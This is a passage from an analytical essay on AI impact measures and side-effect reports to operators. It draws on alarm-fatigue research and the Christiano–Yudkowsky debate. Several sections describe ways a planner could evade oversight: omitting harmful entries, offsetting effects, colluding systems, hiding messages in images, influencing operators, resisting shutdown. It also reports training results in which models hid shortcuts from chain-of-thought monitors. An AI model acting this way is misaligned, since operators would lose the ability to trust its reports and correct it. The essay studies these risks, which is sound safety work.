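
It is also unclear how much the warnings protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction warnings changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harm they were meant to prevent. The estimate is consistent with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) covers 69 studies and more kinds of alerts, and nearly all of those studies found better prescribing.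 Most of the ones that measured patients' health found a benefit there too.

### What reduced the number of alarms

Stricter criteria can remove a lot of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a hospital whose new system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%. If the new criteria kept every significant alert, about a third of the remaining alerts were significant, but whether they kept them all can't be determined from the drop in volume alone.

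Results for bedside alarms vary more. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies. In one, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% cut needless alarms by up to 43%. In another, total alarms rose after staff tailored the limits to each patient. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found no good evidence that combining several measures works better than using one, or that the improvements last.

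### How far the comparison holds

Operators would have some advantages over hospital staff. Checking reports could be their main job, whereas a warning interrupts a doctor who is trying to treat someone. The system can also wait for an answer, but a patient whose heart has stopped needs help immediately.

In other ways the operators' job is harder. A doctor can often dismiss a warning in seconds because she knows the patient. Operators first learn of an unexpected effect from the report, so even a false alarm may take them a while to dismiss. Doctors also see the same warnings repeatedly and can sometimes find out what happened afterwards, but operators who approve an effect that takes twenty years to do harm get no such feedback.

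An override rate of 80% therefore doesn't predict how operators will respond to reports. The finding that people respond less carefully to alarms that are usually false is more likely to apply to them. Bonafide and colleagues cite psychology experiments outside hospitals in which people quickly learned to ignore such alarms or respond to them more slowly.

### Fitting the list to the budget

Grouping similar entries saves the most time when a few causes produce most of the list. In Leuven, one combination of drug types accounted for 44% of the "very severe" warnings. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in intensive care. They recommended that monitors signal one common heart rhythm problem only when it starts and when it stops. A report could likewise list an ongoing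 effect once and repeat it only if the effect changes. As with the pharmacy closures, a single entry may cover cases that need different answers.

Operators can also make quick checks first and save detailed checks for entries that look suspicious. In the better order from the table, the top 400 entries contain 9.6 of the 10 important effects. Suppose a quick check flags 80% of the important effects and 8% of the harmless ones. That leaves 39 entries for detailed checks, which is within the team's budget, and 7.7 of them are important. Detailed checks alone would have found 5.7. But the quick checks also dismiss about two important effects, which will tend to be the ones that look harmless at first glance.

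A third option is for the system to halt whenever its list exceeds the budget. This supplies the default that Yudkowsky's fallback lacks, because an effect nobody has reviewed then counts as refused. The drawback is delay. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a warning that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering a blood thinner together with a particular antibiotic. The warning delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. If a cure for cancer would save 20,000 lives a day and the plan turned out to be fine, spending 25 days on detailed checks would lead to 500,000 avoidable deaths. Operators would be under great pressure to approve the rest of the list unread.

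Finally, a second AI could read every entry and pass on only the suspicious ones. But it might have the same gaps in its knowledge as the first AI, and would then dismiss the same disasters. Hospitals have tried similar software, which uses doctors' past responses to learn which alerts to hide. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that this has proved feasible in single-site studies. But if a third of overrides are mistakes, as in the sample from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, software that learns from overrides will also learn to hide warnings that doctors should have heeded.

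Operators could audit the entries that the second AI dismisses, but rare mistakes are hard to find this way. If 2 of 960 dismissed entries are important, operators who audit ten random entries a day will find an important one about every 48 days.

### The cost of keeping people involved

Christiano's more basic objection, in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, was that a system that needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision will soon become impractical. People will need AI help to make those decisions, and the AI systems that help them will need human decisions too, so the work multiplies. Suppose one decision requires ten answers from people, each of these requires ten more, and each of those another ten. The total is 1,110 answers, or about two and a half days' work for Yudkowsky's ten checkers.

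Christiano's alternative was a system that consults people only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what they would have answered. He argued that if the original system is safe with human involvement, this version will not fail catastrophically unless it predicts inaccurately.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted this reasoning but did not expect the predictions to be reliable at the most critical moments. In one of his examples, people would make an important remark in at least one of every hundred rounds of instructions, but the best prediction for any single round is that they will not. A system that always acts on the most likely answer would therefore never predict the remark, and its absence from all hundred rounds could be catastrophic.

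He preferred a system that avoids unnecessary effects and reports the large ones it expects, even if this leads to some "needless checks". He thought a system that could safely do without them would probably be much harder to build.

This answer works only if people can keep up with the needless checks, and Yudkowsky feared in the *Low impact* comments that they could not. Whether they can depends largely on how often the system needs a decision. If it proposes one large plan a month, ten checkers can make nearly 10,000 checks on each plan, but if it makes a hundred decisions an hour for eight hours a day, the same ten checkers can make only about one check for every two decisions.

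## How a harmful effect can escape the list

Checkers can judge only the effects on their list, no matter how many checkers there are or how much time they have. A harm may be missing because the system did not foresee it, or impossible to pick out because the measure scores everything highly. A harm can also escape when the system predicts it correctly and the measure works as intended, because a change small enough to score low can still do great damage.

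### Harms without a large event

Suppose a hospital robot navigates by radio tags and removes the printed room numbers so that the doors are easier to clean. Visitors get lost, and a doctor running to an emergency may enter the wrong room. Relative reachability without a discount scores this as zero, because the robot can put the numbers back. Attainable utility gives it almost nothing, because the robot never needed the numbers. This measure uses the machine's abilities as a stand-in for people's, which are harder to model, and that fails when people depend on something the machine can do without.

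A count of changed features would catch the change to the door numbers, since there are hundreds of them. But it would rank publishing one patient's medical history below repainting the lobby, because the publication adds only a few kilobytes to a public page.

Other harms build up from individually harmless changes. Suppose a system carries out 200 tasks a year for a water company, and each task permanently removes 0.3% of a river's remaining flow. If the system compares the river after each task with the river as it was that morning, no single loss is large enough to report, even though the river loses 45% of its flow over the year.

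Operators can also catch this by comparing the combined effect of all the tasks with a baseline in which the system did none of them. Yudkowsky noticed that if this running total were used as a penalty, the system would gain by steering its operators towards less ambitious orders, or by building something that controls the weather so that later actions don't disturb it. A total that only appears in a report doesn't give the system this incentive. However, if 200 separate systems each take 0.3% of the river, none of them has a large total. One known problem that Armstrong and Levinstein list for their approach is that a series of AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together.

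### Drifting into disaster

Gradual change also underlies an objection to impact measures in general. In an online discussion, a critic suggested that any impact measure must depend on human values, miss some catastrophe, or stop the AI from doing anything useful. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility, replied that critics should first describe a terrible outcome that has a low objective impact, and that he had not yet seen one.

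Christiano answered this challenge with the bad outcome he considered most likely. In that outcome, AI makes the world change faster and faster, people understand less and less of what is happening, and they come to rely on AI so much that they can no longer choose where they are going. He argued that any resulting catastrophe would not come from people wanting a small effect and getting a large one. Many things people want from AI, such as help designing and enforcing agreements on dangerous technology, would also have enormous effects. He therefore doubted that terrible outcomes involve more impact, in any objective sense, than intended ones. He accepted that low impact would be useful if everyone had decided not to transform the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident, but he thought this unlikely.

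Turner responded that impact limits would help slow the drift, because no single system could push the world far in any direction. With a good measure, the joint impact of several systems would not exceed the sum of their limits.

Turner's challenge is reasonable, but even if nobody could meet it, that would be weak evidence that no such outcome exists. Armstrong and Levinstein warn in their own work that researchers who keep patching an idea stop "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", rather than when it is safe.

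Part of Christiano's objection is that wanted effects are as large as unwanted ones. This doesn't matter for reporting, because both go on the list and people choose between them. The other part, gradual drift, is a more serious problem. People could become dependent on AI through thousands of plans that each deserve approval, and no plan's list would contain the entry "people can no longer manage without AI".

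### Escapes that a search will find

The door numbers and the river escape the list by accident. A planner that searches many plans for one with a low score will find ways to escape the list much more often, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a measure without odd exceptions.

A system offsets an effect when it counteracts a change it has made, bringing the world closer to the baseline. The system that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death statistics level is offsetting, and so is the robot that puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues found that penalties based on plain inaction caused the robot to do this whenever they penalized taking the vase off at all. The robot gets its reward once but is penalized at every step for as long as the vase is whole.

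Lindner and colleagues say an agent that offsets its effects "covers up its tracks", but note that people often want offsetting, as when a robot closes the front door behind it. They suggest that a system should undo changes it made on the way to the goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of reaching it. One proposed fix allows all offsetting but keeps rewarding the system while the task remains complete, so that the system would lose more than it gains by undoing the result. They object that this reward may also outweigh any damage the result causes. It also gives the system a reason to avoid being switched off, because the reward would stop.

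Offsetting is less likely to hide a harmful effect if the report scores each event separately. The cancer plan would produce two very large entries, one for the millions of lives saved and one for the millions of people killed, whereas an entry for total deaths per year would show no change. Totals and averages are therefore poor entries unless the report also lists what went into them.

A harmful effect can go unreported when either of two systems would cause it without the other. Suppose two systems are damming a river together, and either would finish the dam alone if the other stopped. Each compares its plan with a baseline in which it does nothing. In that baseline the other system builds the dam, so the valley floods anyway. Both systems correctly calculate that they make almost no difference, and neither reports the flood. A single system could create the same situation by building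 a backup of itself during an earlier task.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar arrangement deliberately, to get a large effect that people want. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given two coordinates. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, calculate one coordinate each. Each is designed to optimize only for the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so each can supply the correct number and still count as having a low impact. Because both are in fact switched on, the laser receives both correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

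To prevent unwanted combinations, they suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch, not a proof that no other problems exist. For reporting, the operators could instead use one baseline in which all their systems are idle, and the flood would then appear on the list. This works only for systems the operators know about. If a rival company's system would have built the dam, the operators would probably still want an entry for the flood, with a note that it is likely to happen anyway.

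When a designer blocks a plan, the next-best plan is often nearly the same, and the impact measure may miss its harm. Suppose a system has to empty a chemical warehouse quickly, and its report always includes predicted discharges into the river. If the operators refuse a plan that does this, the best remaining plan may send the chemicals into a storm drain that the system's model does not connect to the river. The report would then omit the river pollution.

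A harmful effect can escape the list even if nothing in the system aims for a low score. Suppose 10% of a system's possible plans are harmless, and the report omits the harm in 5% of the others. If the system proposes plans at random and the operators approve the first one with no reported harm, that plan will be harmful 31% of the time. If only 1% of the possible plans are harmless, as may be true of a very ambitious task, the figure rises to 83%. The operators refuse only plans with reported harms, so plans with unreported harms make up a larger share of those approved than of those proposed.

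This problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system trained to get a high score in a video game. Once it can find glitches that produce points, it will exploit them and ignore the parts of the game the programmers care about.

A participant in the discussion with Turner combined several of these escapes in a scenario where a system creates a hidden helper solely to keep everything the measure tracks as it would otherwise have been. Turner replied that the helper's existence would change what the main system could achieve, so attainable utility would register it. The participant answered that the helper could compensate for that too. They did not settle the question, and settling it seems to require a proof that covers every possible plan.

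### What the planner gains from a low score

How hard a planner searches for such escapes depends on what it gains from them.

| Use of the score | What the planner gains from a lower score |
|---|---|
| Penalty | More reward for every unit, whether or not the effect is harmful |
| Fixed limit | Permission to act, if the plan would otherwise exceed the limit |
| Report that cannot change what happens to the plan | Nothing |
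| Report that can delay or stop the plan | Faster approval and a better chance of getting it |

The third row describes a pure report, which is useful for preparing people for the consequences. But the operators in Yudkowsky's fallback can refuse a plan, and checking takes time. If the planner predicts this and its objective counts only completed tasks, it will expect each entry on the list to reduce the number of tasks it completes. This again gives it an incentive to keep effects off the list, which reporting was supposed to remove.

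The new form is worse in one respect. A penalty encourages the system to hide or shrink any large effect, but the prospect of refusal encourages it to hide mainly the effects that people would object to, which the report is meant to reveal. Suppose a report has 40 entries, and the operators have a 1% chance of refusing the plan over each of the 39 harmless entries and a 90% chance of refusing it over the one harmful entry. If these chances are independent, the plan has about a 7% chance of approval. Leaving out one harmless entry raises this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while leaving out the harmful one raises it to 68%.

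The operators' limited attention gives the planner another incentive to lower a harmful effect's score. If operators can check only the top 40 entries, the planner can keep them from seeing the effect by bringing its score below that of the 40th entry, even if the effect stays on the list.

### Keeping the answer away from the planner

The obvious protection is to choose the plan before scoring its effects. One component chooses the plan using only the task's objective. A second component, trained only to predict accurately, lists the plan's effects. A fixed formula scores them, and neither the scores nor the operators' answers go back to the planner.

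This works until the operators refuse a plan. A planner that learns nothing from the refusal will propose the same plan again. If it learns only to try something else, repeated refusals select for plans whose harms the report misses, as in the example above. If developers retrain the planner on approved plans, approval becomes part of its objective after all. The same happens if they keep whichever version of the system gets the most approvals. If one language model both plans and predicts, training one ability may change the other.

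Another design leaves the planner informed but makes it act as though the operators' answer could not matter. Alice and Bob work this way. Each may be almost certain that the other is running, yet calculates its coordinate as if the other were not. A planner built the same way would choose its plan as if the operators approved everything, so it would gain nothing by tampering with the report. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that their arrangement breaks down if the two AIs are robots that can move around and see each other. Each robot must then act on an assumption that its own observations contradict, and its behaviour is likely to become undefined. A planner that assumes approval would be in a similar position after watching its operators refuse ten plans.

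They also point out that the AI calculates the score from its own probability estimates, so a change in how it processes its inputs could alter what the score measures, even if nobody changes the formula. They were not fully reassured by the counterargument that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its later versions have a low impact too. That argument also does not apply to a planner with no stake in the score, which has no reason either to corrupt the measure or to keep it working.

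Hiding the answers from the planner also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues' robot chooses good questions because it works out what it could do after each possible answer, and a planner that ignores answers cannot do this. Their robot benefits when operators say yes, but this is harmless in their model because nothing the robot does can change the operators' minds. A system that writes its own queries may well be able to influence what operators decide.

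### Influence on the operators

If a system's plans need approval, it gains when its operators become easier to satisfy. They might check less carefully, set less ambitious tasks or add broader headings to the list of allowed effects. Yudkowsky wrote that if programmers can exempt certain consequences, the system must not prefer that they exempt more, and must not look for consequences they are likely to exempt by mistake. Taylor and colleagues describe a related incentive. Programmers who find a flaw in a system's objective will want to fix it, so a system that understands this can protect its current objective by hiding the flaw.

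A system can influence operators even if every entry on its list is true. With a world population of eight billion, "40,000 additional deaths" and "a rise in mortality of 0.0005 percentage points" can describe the same effect. If training rewards approval, the system will tend to use whichever wording gets more approvals, even if nothing in it represents an aim to mislead anyone. A fixed format would help with numbers, but someone still has to name each effect and decide what to compare it with.

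An impact measure can't easily limit the influence of a system's reports, because a useful report has to have a large effect. A report that stops a disastrous plan may have a larger effect than anything else the system does that year. Armstrong and Levinstein face the same difficulty with an AI that sends people a message. They exempt the content of the message from the measure, which still blocks other routes of influence but doesn't make the message itself safe.

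They suggest reducing the danger by limiting the message to something people might have received anyway. In their example, an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand. If the AI is off, a random process picks the stock, so the same advice has a one in a thousand chance of being given. Turning the AI on only makes a good choice more likely. A report could be restricted in a similar way, such as to a form with a fixed set of boxes to tick. This would leave less room for persuasion, but the form might have no box for the effect that matters.

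### Training a system to report on itself

Deciding what a report should contain is part of what Taylor and colleagues call informed oversight, the problem of training a system to act in ways that its overseers can assess accurately. Even an overseer more intelligent than the system can miss bad actions, because some are easier to carry out than to detect. A system told to write an original novel could copy an existing one and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. A person comparing the two books would notice the copying at once, but would first have to know which book to look for.

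They describe a suggestion by Christiano that the system should produce two outputs, an action $a$ and a report $r$ that helps the overseer evaluate it. For the novel, $a$ is the text and $r$ could be a list of the works that it copies or refers to. The report should be as informative as possible even when it lowers the score of the action, for instance by revealing the plagiarism. Training therefore has to reward two things at once, which one can write as

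$$\text{total reward} = E(a \mid r) + w\,I(r \mid a)$$

$E(a \mid r)$ is the overseer's evaluation of the action after reading the report, $I(r \mid a)$ is how informative the overseer judges the report to be, and $w$ sets the weight of the second part.

The difficulty is that the overseer can mark a report down only for omissions that it discovers. Suppose an honest novel earns an evaluation of 60, and a copied one earns 100 if the overseer doesn't notice. A report that appears complete earns $w$. If the overseer discovers the copying, the system gets nothing. When the chance of discovery is $q$, honesty pays better only if

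$$60 + w > (1 - q)(100 + w), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{40}{100 + w}$$

If the report earns no reward, the overseer has to catch more than 40% of the copied novels. That threshold falls to 20% with $w = 100$ and to 10% with $w = 300$. A larger reward for informative reports makes up for weaker detection, but the overseer always has to catch some of the omissions.

Inspection sometimes can't detect a harmful effect at all. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least significant digits of the image data. Those digits would be random in an innocent picture, and the encrypted ones look random to anyone without the key. A second system inspecting the pictures has no effective way to tell the difference, even if it is much more intelligent than the first. In the formula, $q$ is then zero and no value of $w$ is large enough.

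The form of the report is also an open question. Designers who have thought of plagiarism and hidden messages can ask for a list of sources and an account of how the system chose each digit, but neither would reveal an offence they had not thought of. An impact measure could help, because designers could use it to ask about any large effect without naming the offence in advance. But it would not help with messages hidden in cat pictures, where the change to the image is tiny and the harm depends on who reads the message.

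### When training penalised the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text to look for shortcuts, which are ways of earning credit in training without doing the task as intended. The text shows what can happen when training penalises a system for what it discloses, although it is not a report to operators.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

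Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

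Google's result is good evidence that training can remove a disclosure without removing the behaviour. A developer who lets operators' objections to an entry feed back into training should expect the same risk, because the system can avoid the objection by changing either its plan or what it writes in the entry. The result does not show how often a system trained to write reports would leave out a large effect, because Google studied one small run that was not part of any production model, and nobody had asked the model for a list of effects. It also does not show that the model meant to hide anything, since training could have produced the change by rewarding attempts that happened not to contain the telltale words.

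Accidentally grading a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, during reinforcement learning (RL) does not always do measurable damage. OpenAI examined its own cases in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) and became less worried about those particular incidents, although it still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. The amount of pressure seems to matter. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that mild pressure could produce more capable and better-behaved agents, but that with too much pressure, agents hid their intent and still took shortcuts at a significant rate.

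Penalising only a model's final output may be no safer than penalising its reasoning. In simple tasks in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, and the model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A report is an output, so penalising a system for unwelcome entries could remove them from its reasoning as well. Operators would then lose a way of checking whether the report is complete.

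Even a penalty that has nothing to do with harm can make text less informative. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (2026) describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips. When training penalised long reasoning, the model switched to abbreviations that made its reasoning hard to follow. Operators with limited attention will want short reports, but rewarding a system for brevity could make its reports less informative too. It would be safer to let the system write the full list and shorten it afterwards, so that length never affects the reward.

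## Defining size by formula or learning what people object to

Removing a hospital's door numbers gets a low score because nothing in the formula represents the visitors who will get lost. The alternative is to train the system on people's reactions until it can predict which changes they would object to. Christiano argued for this in the comments on Arbital's *Low impact* page, and he and Yudkowsky continued the argument in those on two related pages.

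### Christiano's argument

The *Low impact* page compared an impact measure with a list of bad effects. Christiano replied that nobody needs such a list, because a system could avoid any change that it predicts a person would call "problematic" if asked. If it predicts badly, it will be unsure about many changes, and it can respond sensibly, for instance by avoiding those changes or asking about them.

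He then argued that a system of this kind loses nothing by not having a measure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system can learn to recognise big changes.
2. A big change has some probability of being important, meaning that people would object to it.
3. A reasonable learner predicts importance at least as well as the simple rule that every big change is important with that probability.
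4. If the system uses its predictions properly, better predictions lead to results that are at least as good.
5. So a learner does at least as well as a system that has a measure and orders to avoid or flag big changes.

The third step depends on new cases resembling the training cases. Suppose a learner trains on 10,000 changes made by household robots. The rule "people object to big changes" gives the right answer for 9,000 of them, and the rule "people object to harm to a person, an animal or a possession" gives the right answer for 9,900. The learner adopts the second rule and ignores size, because size adds almost nothing to its accuracy. Later, the system plans a cure that will alter soil bacteria all over the world. It cannot connect this change to any such harm, so it predicts that nobody will object, although the size rule would have flagged it.

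Christiano raised this possibility himself, asking whether Yudkowsky's concern was that a predictor of objections might ignore size and use some other strategy that works better in simple environments but generalises worse. He was mainly thinking of the change from a weak system with dumb plans to a smarter one whose cleverer plans might be partly optimised to look low-impact.

He still preferred learning because it had a better track record than working things out by hand and was easier to combine with existing AI systems. He also doubted that "low impact" has a clean definition. On Arbital's page about open subproblems, he added that framing safety as a learning problem turns vague philosophical questions into precise technical ones. Researchers could then find which parts are hardest to learn and perhaps solve those by hand. He might therefore have eventually accepted a hand-built measure,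 but he thought it was a strange place to start.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had not been assuming a fixed list either. He worried that teaching a system the whole category of things to avoid would fail. He would have been much less worried if there were a simple, trainable concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, still allowed very useful large actions and held up under strong optimisation.

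He studied low impact directly mainly because people could then understand what a system had learned. An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still be fooled by the right pattern of static. A system trained to flag dangerous plans might fail similarly the next time its options expand. If the developers know which concept of impact it is using, they have more reason to expect it to work on the new options.

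The formulas described earlier partly support Yudkowsky. Anyone can work out from the attainable-utility formula that it will give a low score to taking a master key that would otherwise have stayed on its hook. It is much harder to find such gaps in a trained predictor before the case comes up. But knowing where a formula fails doesn't repair it, and none of the four formulas is the simple core he hoped for.

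He was also nervous that no one could test the disagreement before the stakes were high. If simple learning systems did badly, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them. If they did well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were the same as the training problems. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

Another comment on the page about open subproblems passes on an example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. The learned judgement had failed once the robot started optimising for it. The team apparently fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints, a measurement chosen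 by hand.

### Acting on predicted answers

Christiano's proposal, which came up in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* page, is to convert a system that always consults people into one that rarely does and otherwise acts on predicted answers. Because the checks are rare, they can be thorough. In a related comment, Christiano pointed out that a judge who evaluates only 1% of the work can use 50 times as many resources on each evaluation as the work itself took, which on average increases total resource use by only half.

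If the original system is safe, a catastrophe would require an inaccurate prediction. Christiano also made the stronger claim that if the people involved behave sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, in which the system believes it is in a simulation where a hostile AI is about to replace the person it is predicting.

The stronger claim rests on the idea that most wrong predictions cause ordinary mistakes. A system that predicts Christiano's instructions shouldn't predict one that foreseeably gets him killed, and it doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to avoid that error. He also suggested training a classifier to flag any instruction that a person would have even a 1% chance of vigorously objecting to. With a threshold that low, he expected it to catch most of the instructions that people would object to.

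Yudkowsky replied with an example about ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The person finds this mistake absurd, but the prediction was reasonable given the earlier answers. The contents of the barrels stand for the parts of human judgement that past answers don't reveal. Yudkowsky was willing to accept Christiano's claim if "good enough" predictions meant accurate ones, not just reasonable ones given the data.

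His example of a remark that people would make at least once in a hundred rounds shows how small errors can add up. He expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would be almost certain by the hundredth round that people would make the remark. But a system with incomplete knowledge of people might not be, and there may be no final round, only a gradual decline. Choosing answers at random according to their predicted probabilities would help only partly. If the system gives the remark a 1% chance in each round, there is still a 37% chance that the remark never appears in a hundred rounds. Occasionally consulting real people would help even less if the remark belongs to one particular round, because a system that consults them in 1% of rounds has a 99% chance of missing that one.

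By the end, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on much of this, including that the converted system can only be as safe as the original and that its predictions must actually be correct. Christiano also accepted that something may go wrong if plans are optimised to avoid being classified as objectionable, but he thought such optimisation should never happen. Yudkowsky feared that a search for approved plans would find one that the person would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. Better prediction would not prevent this, because the system would have predicted the approval correctly.

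Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about which kinds of system to build. Yudkowsky expected that a system that could predict people reliably would take much less work to convert than to build, but he doubted that most of the limited systems worth building could predict people that well. Christiano thought that people are needed only where they can do something the AI cannot, and Yudkowsky agreed about early systems.

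### How well models predict objections

Language models have since become good enough to test part of this, but researchers do not seem to have measured how well the models predict people's objections to a plan's side effects. The closest studies are about permissions, interruptions and moral judgements.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which of their personal data an imaginary assistant could share. A model that had seen some of a person's answers predicted the others with 85.1% accuracy, and with 94.4% accuracy on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. Without any of the person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below the 69% or so it would have reached by always predicting "allow". Even with the full history, the model would have allowed 15% of the requests that people refused.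 The test was also easier than real use because it included only firm answers, where people had chosen to "always" or "never" share something.

Accuracy is especially misleading when objections are rare. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent and trained models to predict when users would step in. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same score as always predicting that nobody steps in. It found some of the interventions, but its F1 score for them, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.30 out of 1. Some users stepped in to help when the agent got stuck, not because they objected to what it was doing. Even so, 16 people who tried an agent with this kind of prediction rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the same agent without it.

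A model can also do well on average and badly for a particular person. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), models decided whether phone apps should get access to things like the camera or contacts. They matched the majority's decision in up to 86% of cases, but agreed with some individuals only 27% of the time. When people disagreed with a model, they were shown its decision and reasons, and 49% of the time they then preferred its choice. The model may have corrected careless answers, or its explanation may have persuaded people to change their minds. In either case, people's first answers are imperfect data for training a predictor.

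Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulated day of errands in which an assistant tried to take seven actions beyond its task. A reviewing model referred all seven to the user, which is a perfect result if the aim is to detect actions nobody asked for. But the 44 people who received these requests approved 46% of them, including 84% of the requests to phone the airport and 30% of those to announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals may have been careless, but detecting unrequested actions is clearly not the same as predicting objections.

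Models do better on clear-cut cases than on contested ones, which are the ones operators most need to hear about. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgements of real moral dilemmas were close to people's when people largely agreed with each other. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), where the right answer depended on the circumstances, plain language models matched the majority only about 30% of the time, and did worse on contested actions such as stealing or protesting than on clearer ones.

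### Unfamiliar cases

The step in Christiano's argument that depends on familiar cases is harder to test, because researchers have to find cases unlike anything in a model's training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. Four models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones.

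In one scenario, someone campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When the researchers changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully", people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. All four models are much weaker than today's, which would probably detect most of these changes. But the result shows that a predictor can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar cases while responding to the wrong features.

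Newer work suggests that models can reach the same moral verdicts as people while attributing different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models mostly ranked the doctor's moral character as people did. But every model rated the doctor as more motivated to help others when the doctor reported the fraud, whereas people's ratings of that motive didn't change. If verdicts depend on the motives attributed, the models could disagree with people in a case where the motive matters more.

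The most direct evidence on changed conditions comes from economic games. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used records of earlier games to write short profiles of how people behave, and gave these to a model that simulated new players. The profiles improved predictions when the new game was of the same type but had different rules, such as different payoffs or ways to punish others. Profiles from one type of game helped unevenly in predicting another, and sometimes made the predictions worse than using no profile. Although the study predicted how groups behave, not what individuals object to, it fits Yudkowsky's concern fairly well, because what the model had learned carried over to new rules but not reliably to a new kind of situation.

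More training on human data may narrow the gap. Chiron, the model introduced in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), was trained on 1.4 million decisions and predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general models. Progress may be uneven across subjects, though. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures a model's knowledge by how much data from the task itself would be needed to predict equally well. In a long-running survey of household incomes, that amount was considerable for some economic variables and much smaller for others. Developers could use the same measure to find out how many real answers from operators a model's knowledge can replace for each kind of effect.

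### A learned ranking with a size limit

On this evidence, Christiano was right about ordinary effects. A language model can predict that people will mind if their medical records become public, which no impact measure can do. But there is much less reason to trust a learned predictor on the large, strange effects that Yudkowsky's fallback is meant to catch.

One can combine the two by letting a predictor rank the effects while a defined measure guarantees that the operators hear about the very large ones. The system asks about effect $i$ if

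$$s_i \ge S \quad \text{or} \quad p_i \ge P$$

Here $s_i$ is the size of the effect according to the measure and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the operators will object to it. The developers fix $S$ in advance. $P$ can vary, so that the effects most likely to draw objections fill the rest of the attention budget. The predictor can add small effects to the list but cannot remove a very large one.

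Suppose a plan to cure cancer has six unexpected effects and the operators have time to check three:

| Effect | Size | Predicted chance of objection | Would the operators object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil bacteria change worldwide | 900 | 1% | Yes |
| Pension funds pay out for longer | 400 | 5% | No |
| Cancer wards close | 300 | 8% | No |
| Drug companies lose sales | 200 | 10% | No |
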